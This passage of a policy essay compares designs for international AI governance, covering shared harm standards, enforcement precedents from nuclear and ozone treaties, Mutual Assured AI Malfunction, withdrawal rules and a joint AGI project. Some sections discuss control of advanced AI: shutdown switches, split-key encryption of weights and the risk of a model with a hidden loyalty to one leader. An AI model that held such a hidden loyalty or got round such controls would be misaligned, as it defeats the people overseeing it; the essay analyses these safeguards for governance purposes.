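| EU AI Act | Companies anywhere that serve the EU market | Bans in force; most high-risk duties postponed |
| Chinese rules | Companies that serve the public in mainland China | In force |

### Which harms rivals can define together

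Chinese rules on AI also show how a common standard could be used for censorship. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, providers should keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and make sure it refuses at least 95% of them. The risks covered include discrimination and invasion of privacy, but also inciting the overthrow of the state and harming the national image. The method is similar to the fraud test in the Kenyan example, as both use a set of questions, a pass mark and a check by officials. An international body that certified chatbots as "safe" without specifying which harms it meant could end up certifying censored ones.

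International rules have been misused like this before. Amnesty International accused India in 2023 of using FATF's rules on terrorist financing as a pretext to restrict charities and activists. Human rights groups make a similar complaint about the UN Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in 2024. It has useful provisions against child abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent. But it also lets governments ask each other for electronic evidence about any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, which in some countries includes criticising the ruler.

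Even friendly democracies don't always define harm the same way. In the network's language test, one prompt was meant to test whether models would help copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* illegally. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The poem is still protected in Britain, so the same answer could be acceptable in one member country and a violation in another.

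Supporters of common rules reply that the rules can be limited to harms all sides recognise. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes a convention that would set only a minimum standard against some of the worst AI behaviour and leave other protections to separate agreements. The convention could start with a few countries and let others join later.

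Common standards work well for some harms. In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, while Britain and the EU opened investigations. These governments disagree about pornography in general, but they all objected to sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. Fraud, impersonation for theft and encouraging a child to commit suicide are also good candidates for common standards, because each involves an identifiable victim and an act that most legal systems already condemn.

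"Disinformation", "extremism" and "social stability" are poor candidates for common standards, because officials would have to decide which opinions are true or loyal. A narrow agreement should list its harms in full, publish most of its test questions and forbid certifiers to give AI systems credit for refusing requests unrelated to those harms. Countries could still impose stricter rules at home, but others would have no duty to recognise them. For example, China could keep requiring its chatbots to avoid political subjects, but a certificate valid in Kenya would not depend on meeting that requirement.

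These precautions would leave out surveillance, where people may most need protection from their own government. China and the EU could plausibly agree on how accurate facial recognition has to be, but not on whether police may use it to identify everyone at a protest. More accurate software would make such surveillance more effective. Democracies could refuse to export these tools to police forces that use them this way, but they would have to agree without China on which forces to refuse, and those forces could buy from Chinese suppliers.

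## Enforcing the rules and dealing with states outside

Inspections change a government's behaviour only if failing them has consequences. Arms treaties have a rough sequence of responses to failed inspections, from requests for explanation to war, and one or two governments can block it at several points. States that never joined a treaty are a separate problem because they have not broken any commitment.

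### From suspicion to penalty

The table compares the steps under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties with those in MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence. An Executive Council would run that agreement by unanimous decision, with only the United States and China as members at first.

| Step | Who decides under existing treaties | Who can block it | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Inspectors or another member ask questions | The suspected state, by stalling | The state has five days to answer |
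| Challenge inspection | Any member of the chemical treaty can request one; the IAEA's board can demand special access | Three-quarters of the chemical treaty's council, or the suspected state by closing the gate | The Council must approve, so either power can block it |
| Formal finding | A majority of the IAEA's 35-member board | No single government | Both powers must agree |
| Loss of benefits | The board, for the agency's aid; each supplier, for its own exports | Nobody, but another supplier may fill the gap | The Council can require closer monitoring or the surrender of chips |
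| Sanctions | The UN Security Council, for all states; any government, for its own trade | Any of the Security Council's five permanent members | The Council can call for them, and members can impose their own |
| Force | The Security Council; states may also claim self-defence | The same five, though they cannot stop a state that acts alone | Members may act, and the Council reviews whether the force was justified |

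The chemical weapons treaty has the strictest inspection rule, with inspectors able to arrive on 12 hours' notice, according to *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024). But no government requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because finding nothing would embarrass the accuser.

The later enforcement steps depend on the great powers. Wasil describes how the chemical weapons agency suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, while Russia protected Syria from stricter measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the agency did not open an official investigation.

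MIRI's draft has a larger gap. The United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, so the formal sequence would work only against other countries. To restrain each other, the two powers would have to rely on their own intelligence and threats.

### North Korea and Iran

In 1992 IAEA inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and found that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board found it in breach. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply but did not impose sanctions, because China would not support them. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006.

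A bargain with North Korea achieved more than the finding did. In 1994 the country froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

Iran's case took a similar course. An exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006.

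The sanctions helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran limited enrichment and accepted closer inspection in return for relief. Its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran began to exceed them the following year.

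The 2015 Iran nuclear deal stopped permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Great powers can still refuse to carry out a decision that a voting rule prevents them from vetoing.

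By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. A second war followed in 2026.

Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran, favours such an agency but argues that it would not be enough to prevent crises. The IAEA already had access to the important sites and a reputation for sticking to the facts, the two things people want from an AI version. War still broke out, even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran.

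Brundage also describes a "last mile" that inspectors find hard to cover. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium enrichment, but the United States and Israel still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. An agency inspecting AI might likewise know the ten largest data centres well but miss a company's decision to disable a safety feature that slowed its automated research. Nobody knows whether breakout for AI would take months or hours.

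Wasil concludes from this record that inspectors give governments facts they can trust, but compliance varies with politics, so an AI agreement should aim to gain time for safety research rather than to last forever. That aim is sensible. North Korea and Iran both complied best when they were receiving something they could lose, which suggests how an AI agreement could gain that time.

### How the Montreal Protocol brought countries in

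The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for dealing with states outside an agreement. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has ratified it, and they have phased out about 99% of these chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol's trade limits made it expensive for states to stay out. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. As more countries joined, the market outside the treaty shrank, which gave the remaining states more reason to join. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it obeyed the same limits on CFCs as members. Members also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing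 them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided this was impractical. A ban on goods designed with the help of uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

Funding persuaded poorer countries to join. Those that used few CFCs got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join without help with the cost. In 1990 members created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching away from CFCs, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. It began with $160 million for three years, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its committee.

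The controls could also become stricter without a new treaty. The original text only required CFC use to be halved by the end of the century. For chemicals already on the list, members can bring the deadlines forward by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the decision binds those who voted against it. In 1990 they agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification.

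Finally, DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes and expected to sell them, since people didn't care which gas kept their food cold.

| Feature | What AI has | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trade limits | Chips from a few suppliers, which a coalition could withhold | A way to stop open weights at a border |
| A fund | Proposals | Money, and a rule for dividing it |
| Controls that members can tighten | Draft procedures | A voting rule that no single power can block |
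| Substitutes | Narrow systems for tasks such as diagnosis | Anything as useful as a general model without its dangers |

The lack of a substitute is the biggest obstacle to restricting AI the way countries restricted CFCs. Companies lost very little by giving up CFCs once the replacements worked, but a country that gives up a more capable model loses the capability it wanted.

Trade limits look more promising. *Article I*, published on the website of the 2025 book behind MIRI's proposal, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would deny non-members any AI chips, or means of making them, that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. This would put heavy pressure on most countries if China and the United States both joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between those two alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up,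 so the two countries would need to recruit or restrain the others within that time.

The ozone treaty had another advantage, which was that air samples could reveal violations, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell.

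### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Trade limits and funds work slowly, and a great power may ignore both. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects rivals to fall back on sabotage. Under what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that sought dominance through AI would expect others to disable its project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by missile strikes on its data centres. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and improve very quickly.

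Sabotage makes sense only if a rival's lead would be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that it would be, because China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that recursive AI improvement could turn a few months' lead into an enormous gap in capability. Even if they are right about the lead, MAIM depends on four other conditions.

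A rival's project is visible to some extent, because frontier training needs huge, hot data centres and most AI companies are easy to spy on. But Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that buildings and chips reveal too little. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed comparatively little hardware. A country that stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud service could also look as if it were racing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that research is automated gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to act.

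Hendrycks and Khoja respond that, in most projections, recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice it. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But Americans would know at once if the grid failed, whereas they might not know that a Chinese laboratory had automated its research. Failing to detect a breach is therefore a much bigger problem than being vague about the response.

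Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage because large data centres are hard to bury and the chip supply chain is fragile. MIRI expects attacks to delay projects rather than stop them, since developers can return to an earlier saved copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those within its reach. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either.

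The defenders reply that delay is enough if it lasts until states can verify an agreement, and that protecting a project takes time and money that would otherwise speed it up. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival states in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, only missiles would be left to stop them, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

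**The threat is believed.** Governments regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise another difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10, and sabotage stops it with probability s. The state goes ahead if

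(1 − s) × 100 > 10

With these invented numbers, sabotage must succeed at least 90% of the time to work as a deterrent. If the attackers also inflict a punishment worth 50 whether or not the sabotage succeeds, a 40% success rate is enough. This difference illustrates why MIRI thinks MAIM would drift from disabling projects towards punishing countries, which is far more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials understand the stakes, as they did with nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that small early attacks would show resolve, and that a state that continued anyway would at least reveal its intentions.

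**The MAIM proposal assumes that escalation stays contained.** It relies on an agreed ladder of responses, regular talks, and data centres far from cities. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States suggested it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer to risk American dominance rather than attack. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side strikes early because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that talks and clear signals would reduce them. Their answer is a good defence of the talks but a weaker defence of the threats, because a government that has publicly promised to attack will find it harder to hold back when the evidence is doubtful.

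In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it will then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgement, but even a sympathetic reader should hesitate to base a country's security on three uncertain steps in a row.

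Two RAND proposals rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, so that coming second would not be a disaster. Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable.

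### Force against violators

MIRI's agreement also allows force, but as part of a treaty. Members would first try trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, they could launch narrow cyber or military operations against a facility developing superintelligence. They would have to limit the harm to others, explain their reasons publicly and end the operations once the facility stopped that work.

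This scheme is stronger than MAIM on the first two of MAIM's premises. Inspectors would look for unregistered chips and oversized training runs, which are easier to recognise than a recursion, although they could still miss small clusters. A country that cannot buy chips would also struggle to rebuild after an attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that already has chips might break out before others could react, and they rely on strong verification and political will to prevent this.

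The threat's credibility depends on the target. A small country would have to take a joint warning from the United States and China seriously. But if one of those two were the violator, it could block every formal step, leaving the other with something very like MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja make a related argument that rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to stop violations.

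The legal basis for pre-emptive action is doubtful. *Article XII*, on the same website as Article I, cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and accepts that members may have to act pre-emptively. But Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack unanimously. Iraq then expanded its secret weapons programme, so the attack may also have failed to achieve its aim.

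MIRI replies that states which understand the danger may attack anyway, and that a treaty gives them alternatives to try first and rules to follow if they still attack. This is a fair argument for the rules, but they could also make an attack look legitimate when the evidence is poor, as it was before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A treaty that permits force should at least require an inspection first, unless the suspected state refuses one.

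### Leaving the agreement

A member can also escape the rules lawfully, by withdrawing. The notice it has to give should depend on how quickly it could build a forbidden system afterwards:

notice needed = time others need to respond − breakout time after leaving

Suppose the other members would need nine months to agree on penalties or restart their own programmes. A departing state that still had a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, about a month after its withdrawal took effect. It should therefore give at least eight months' notice. MIRI's twelve months would be enough, but Finke's four would leave the others only five months from the notice to respond.

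A longer breakout time is safer than a longer notice period, because a government can ignore a notice period but cannot train a model on chips it no longer has. Scher and colleagues say breakout might take a decade or more if members had dismantled both their chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. This makes the agreement more attractive but leaves much less time to react when a member quits.

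North Korea showed how a state can get around a notice period. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect, and claimed in January 2003 that only that one day remained. An AI agreement should require a state that suspends its withdrawal to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

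Under MIRI's draft agreement, the other members are meant to disable a withdrawing country's AI programme during its one-year notice period. They might manage this with a small country, but the United States or China could spend the year vetoing the removal of its own chips unless the agreement suspended a member's vote on the day it gave notice.

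## Choosing the institutions

Whether a member can veto its own punishment depends on who votes, and proposals for an AI regime settle that in different ways. Most of them resemble one of four designs:

- A loose set of overlapping bodies, each with its own subject and members, which Klein and Patrick expect in the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper.
- An agreement between the United States and China that other countries join later, as in MIRI's draft.
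- A specialised agency that inspects AI in its member countries, modelled on the IAEA.
- A joint project that alone may build the most advanced AI, as in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

The table compares a typical version of each.

| | Overlapping bodies | US-China agreement | Inspection agency | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Different for each body | The two powers, then others | Nearly every country | Nine founders, then other investors |
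| Votes | Each body has its own rule, often consensus | Each of the two powers has a veto | A board, usually by majority | Governments, in proportion to their shares |
| Who holds the most capable systems | Companies, as now | Companies, below a cap | Companies, under inspection | The project |
| Who pays | Each body's members and donors | Probably the two powers | All members, richer ones more | The investors |
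| Speed of rule changes | Fast in small groups, slow at the UN | Fast if both agree, otherwise blocked | Slow for new inspection rights | Fast if the largest investor agrees |

The inspection agency would probably be the slowest to adapt. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA took six years to approve wider inspection rights. An agency also needs limits to check, so it would have to accompany an agreement that sets them. The joint project would change the most, because a single owner would replace the companies now competing at the frontier.

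### Non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) examines which arrangements could restrain governments as well as companies. It argues that professional norms and national standards help with companies but fail when a lead in AI brings military power. That leaves three international options and the possibility that one state comes to dominate.

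The first option, called NPT+, combines non-proliferation with norms of use. A few leading states keep the technology, stop it from spreading, agree on how they will use it, and compensate everyone else, for instance with access to models over the internet. Leading states would find this option easiest to accept because they keep their position. It also needs less intrusive checks, since governments can track goods that cross borders without monitoring each other's laboratories. A state would also gain less by cheating, just as the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first.

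But NPT+ still lets the leaders race each other. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it would be enough only if the leaders eventually had little to gain from taking further risks, as happened once the nuclear powers could all retaliate. NPT+ also needs constant upkeep. After the Cold War, a strict Western system of export controls gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement, partly because the danger seemed to have passed.

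Verified limits on development would address the race itself and accidents during training. Inspectors would have to find a violation early enough for other states to stop it, and each great power would want assurance that it would be no worse off if the agreement collapsed. A cap could also backfire by holding back the leader while others catch up, leaving more competitors just below the limit, any of which could break out of the agreement.

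A monopoly would put the necessary chips or expertise in one international body, following the same reasoning as the American plan of 1946. Inspectors would only need to check whether anyone else had enough chips, not what each owner was doing with them. If the international project were far enough ahead, rivals might not bother to compete. But its lead would not stop a terrorist from designing a biological weapon if a much weaker model were enough to do so.

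Emery‑Xu and colleagues judge NPT+ the most feasible of the three, but they think it is too early to say which would work best.

### Whether great powers give up weapons they need

Their main argument against verified limits is that there is no clear historical case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Countries readily agreed to the biological weapons treaty of 1972 because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, and the Soviet Union broke it anyway. The 1967 treaty on outer space banned nuclear weapons in orbit when few people thought they would be useful there. The United States accepted limits on missile defence in 1972, when such defences barely worked, and left the treaty once they began to look viable.

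Emery‑Xu and colleagues also list about forty arms treaties since 1868 and say that none is a counterexample. Four of those they do not discuss in detail are worth checking:

| Treaty | What it limited | What the powers could rely on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Number and size of battleships | Cruisers and submarines, though neither was a full replacement |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar warheads on submarines, aircraft and longer-range missiles |
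| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Conventional and nuclear weapons |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear warheads ready for use | The 1,550 that each side could keep |

The missile and chemical treaties fit the claim well. The naval treaty is the hardest case for it, because battleships were the main measure of sea power in 1922 and aircraft had not yet replaced them. Britain, the United States and Japan still scrapped some of theirs and largely stopped building new ones for a decade, but each kept a large fleet, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. New START is similar, since both sides kept more than enough warheads to destroy the other.

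The claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Great powers have agreed to own fewer of a weapon they already had, but they have not clearly agreed to forgo a decisive weapon they could still develop. Even this record is weaker evidence than it seems, because there have been few chances to test the claim. The term "ready substitute" is also vague, since after any treaty a historian can usually name another weapon the parties kept.

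The great powers have accepted invasive monitoring before, contrary to what Emery‑Xu and colleagues write. Under the 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors spent years stationed at the gates of each other's missile factories. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, although the paper lists only "national technical means" (a country's own satellites and sensors) for that treaty. The great powers have not, however, accepted inspection of an entire civilian industry.

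For AI, much depends on whether a state that stopped at a cap would have a substitute for what it gave up. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a country from a rival with better AI, the United States and China already have a substitute for the military advantage they would give up, but they would have none for the commercial gains.

### Intelsat and the plan based on it

Intelsat began in 1964 as a joint venture to carry telephone calls and television by satellite. Members bought shares according to how much international traffic they expected to have. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, got 61%, Western European members about 30%, and Canada, Japan and Australia the rest. Votes were proportional to shares, but important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus at least another 12.5%. The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed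 some European support to pass important ones.

These arrangements were temporary. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, Intelsat recalculated shares from each member's actual use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. The American share had fallen to about a quarter by the 1980s. Intelsat never had a complete monopoly, because the Soviet Union set up its own organisation, Intersputnik. Washington also had power beyond its votes through its control over rockets. In the 1970s it agreed to launch a French-German communications satellite only if the satellite did not compete commercially, which strengthened the European case for building the Ariane rocket.

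Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a similar structure for building AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It published the plan as unfinished work and expects many details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, so that China might agree to join later.

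The shares would be:

- 52% for the United States.
- 15% for the other eight founders together.
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries and to companies, which would get profits but no votes.
- 10% for all countries "in good standing", meaning mainly that they do not train very large models without permission. Half would go equally to each country and half by population.

The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Nobody else could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. That is a thousand times MIRI's limit, so a great deal of private development could continue. Countries in good standing would get access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would be cut off from all AI-related trade. If the project made $2 trillion in profit, the Philippines would receive about $1.9 billion,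 less than a fifth of the outsourcing income it would lose in the earlier example.

Forethought's proposal keeps Intelsat's small founding group, its link between investment and votes, and its temporary first treaty, but drops the rule that gradually reduced the American share. The United States would hold 52% of the new project until members agreed on permanent terms, which they would have to do within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the United States might have controlled AGI for several years, and the other members would have little left to bargain with.

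Compared with an American government project, the plan would restrain the leading country and probably share more of the benefits, but it would be more bureaucratic and give spies more targets. Compared with regulated private companies, it would reduce racing but also some innovation. A project under the UN would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but Forethought considers it less feasible and worries about concessions to authoritarian governments.

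The plan would also speed up AI development. Its training runs would be perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise, because the project needs a commanding lead before it can pause. Forethought accepts earlier AGI in return for more control over it. Anyone who shares MIRI's view of superintelligence would reject that tradeoff, because the project ultimately aims to build superintelligence.

The United States has little reason to join at present. Its allies could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, but most such threats would be believable only if governments thought AGI was close.

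### CERN has no monopoly

People often call a joint AI project a "CERN for AI", and Emery‑Xu and colleagues use the phrase as an example of a monopoly. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, works very differently. European governments founded it in 1954 because none of them could easily afford the largest accelerators alone. Members pay according to national income, but each has one vote on the council. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

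CERN has never prevented anyone else from building an accelerator. Fermilab, a competing American laboratory, discovered the top quark in 1995. CERN also does not need inspectors, because nobody has agreed to refrain from particle physics research.

An AI laboratory along these lines could give researchers from many countries enough computing power to study safety or build medical models. It would be much easier to agree on than Forethought's project because no company or government would have to stop anything. For the same reason, it would not slow a race between the United States and China. It also could not be as open as CERN, since publishing the weights of a dangerous model would give everyone access to it.

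### Power in too few hands

The main objection to a central project is that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. Emery‑Xu and colleagues warn that the organisation might seize power, or that a few states might take it over and exclude the rest. Developing countries would have particular reason to worry, because they would hold few votes and none of the hardware. A US-China agreement poses a milder version of this danger, since the two governments would decide which chips other countries may have, and nobody could outvote them.

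Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is safer than a single democracy, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. The safeguards it proposes are the most important part of this argument, but they vary in strength.

One is a special majority for major decisions, such as when to release a model or whether to change the treaty. The draft treaty sets it at two-thirds of the votes, which would constrain a country with 52% only if every share carried a vote. Before anyone has bought the 23% that is for sale, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points already allotted, or 67.5%. Its share of the votes would be the same if companies bought the whole 23%, since they cannot vote. If the project counted votes this way, the United States could change the treaty alone. The main text of the proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds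 of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits that condition and would need to restore it.

Other safeguards are physical. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that shuts the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights so that at least six founders would have to act together to unlock them. Cryptographers know how to split a key into nine pieces so that any six recreate it and any five reveal nothing about it.

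These measures protect a stored model better than one in use. Chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a government that seized a working data centre might find a usable copy in memory. It could also disconnect the shutdown switch before anyone used it. But if any founding government could use the switch alone, it could halt the whole project to win an unrelated dispute.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe a related idea in which a large training run cannot start until each major power has supplied its own digital key. They think the United States and China would be more willing to give each other a key to a third party's system than to their own networks. Their cruder alternative is to build the data centres somewhere that any major power could destroy with ordinary weapons. That might deter a takeover, but it also exposes the project to the dangers of MAIM.

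Forethought would also forbid the project from building an AI loyal to one country or person. This may be the most important rule, since an AI that secretly obeyed one leader could make the voting rules irrelevant. But developers cannot yet prove that a model has no hidden loyalty.

The present arrangement could also concentrate power. If one company or country wins an unregulated race, it will have the same advantage as a central project, with fewer constraints. The case for a central project is therefore stronger the more likely it is that one developer will win such a race decisively, rather than several staying close enough to keep each other in check.

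### Gaps and a choice of forum

Overlapping bodies concentrate power less than a single body would, but they leave gaps. The UN's scientific panel is not allowed to study military AI, the EU's AI Act exempts it, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons do not cover the training of models. An army could secretly train a dangerous general-purpose model without breaking any of their rules.

States can also choose the forum that suits them. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries wanted stricter rules on patents and copyright, but developing countries resisted them in the UN's intellectual property organisation. The rich countries moved the subject to trade negotiations, where they could offer access to their markets, and got a binding agreement in 1994. Similarly, a country that dislikes one body's AI safety standard can join another body with a less strict one and still claim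 to support international cooperation.

With several bodies, one veto cannot stop everything. Russia has held back the talks on autonomous weapons, and the United States voted against the membership of the UN's scientific panel, but the panel still published its report. Small groups can also grow. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that talks between Washington and Moscow led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every country has joined. They also note that the Financial Action Task Force began with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and now has 40 members. In both cases powerful governments wanted the same rules and pressed others to adopt them. Overlapping bodies are much less likely to converge when the great powers sponsor rival ones.

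### China's organisation and the UN at the end of 2026

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the signatories, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries. No member of the G7 or the EU signed, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes.

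More countries have joined since. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, and the Russian trade site Klerk.ru puts the total at 38. Russia's formal acceptance took effect on 26 November. It is less clear whether the agreement itself is legally in force, but WAICO has held its first summit, in Beijing. There, Iran called for affordable access to computing power and proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

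WAICO is meant mainly to spread AI. Klerk.ru's summary of the agreement lists exchanges of technology, coordination of national strategies, joint research and education, and help with using AI in industry and medicine. Neither that summary nor Xinhua's report mentions inspections, voting rules, a budget or limits on training. Since American companies are outside it, WAICO could not control frontier AI development even if its members wanted to. It could still influence which models and technical standards developing countries adopt, and it gives China a forum in which the United States has no vote.

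The United States set up its own group, Pax Silica, in late 2025 to secure the supply chains that AI needs, and the EU has joined it. China has since invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. Europe may therefore have to choose between the two groups or take part in both.

UN secretary-general António Guterres said at the launch of WAICO that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN's own scientific panel and Global Dialogue offer such a seat, under a General Assembly resolution of August 2025. They have the broadest membership of any AI bodies, but neither can inspect a data centre or make a binding rule. Governments would need a new mandate to negotiate limits at the Dialogue's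 next meeting, in May 2027.
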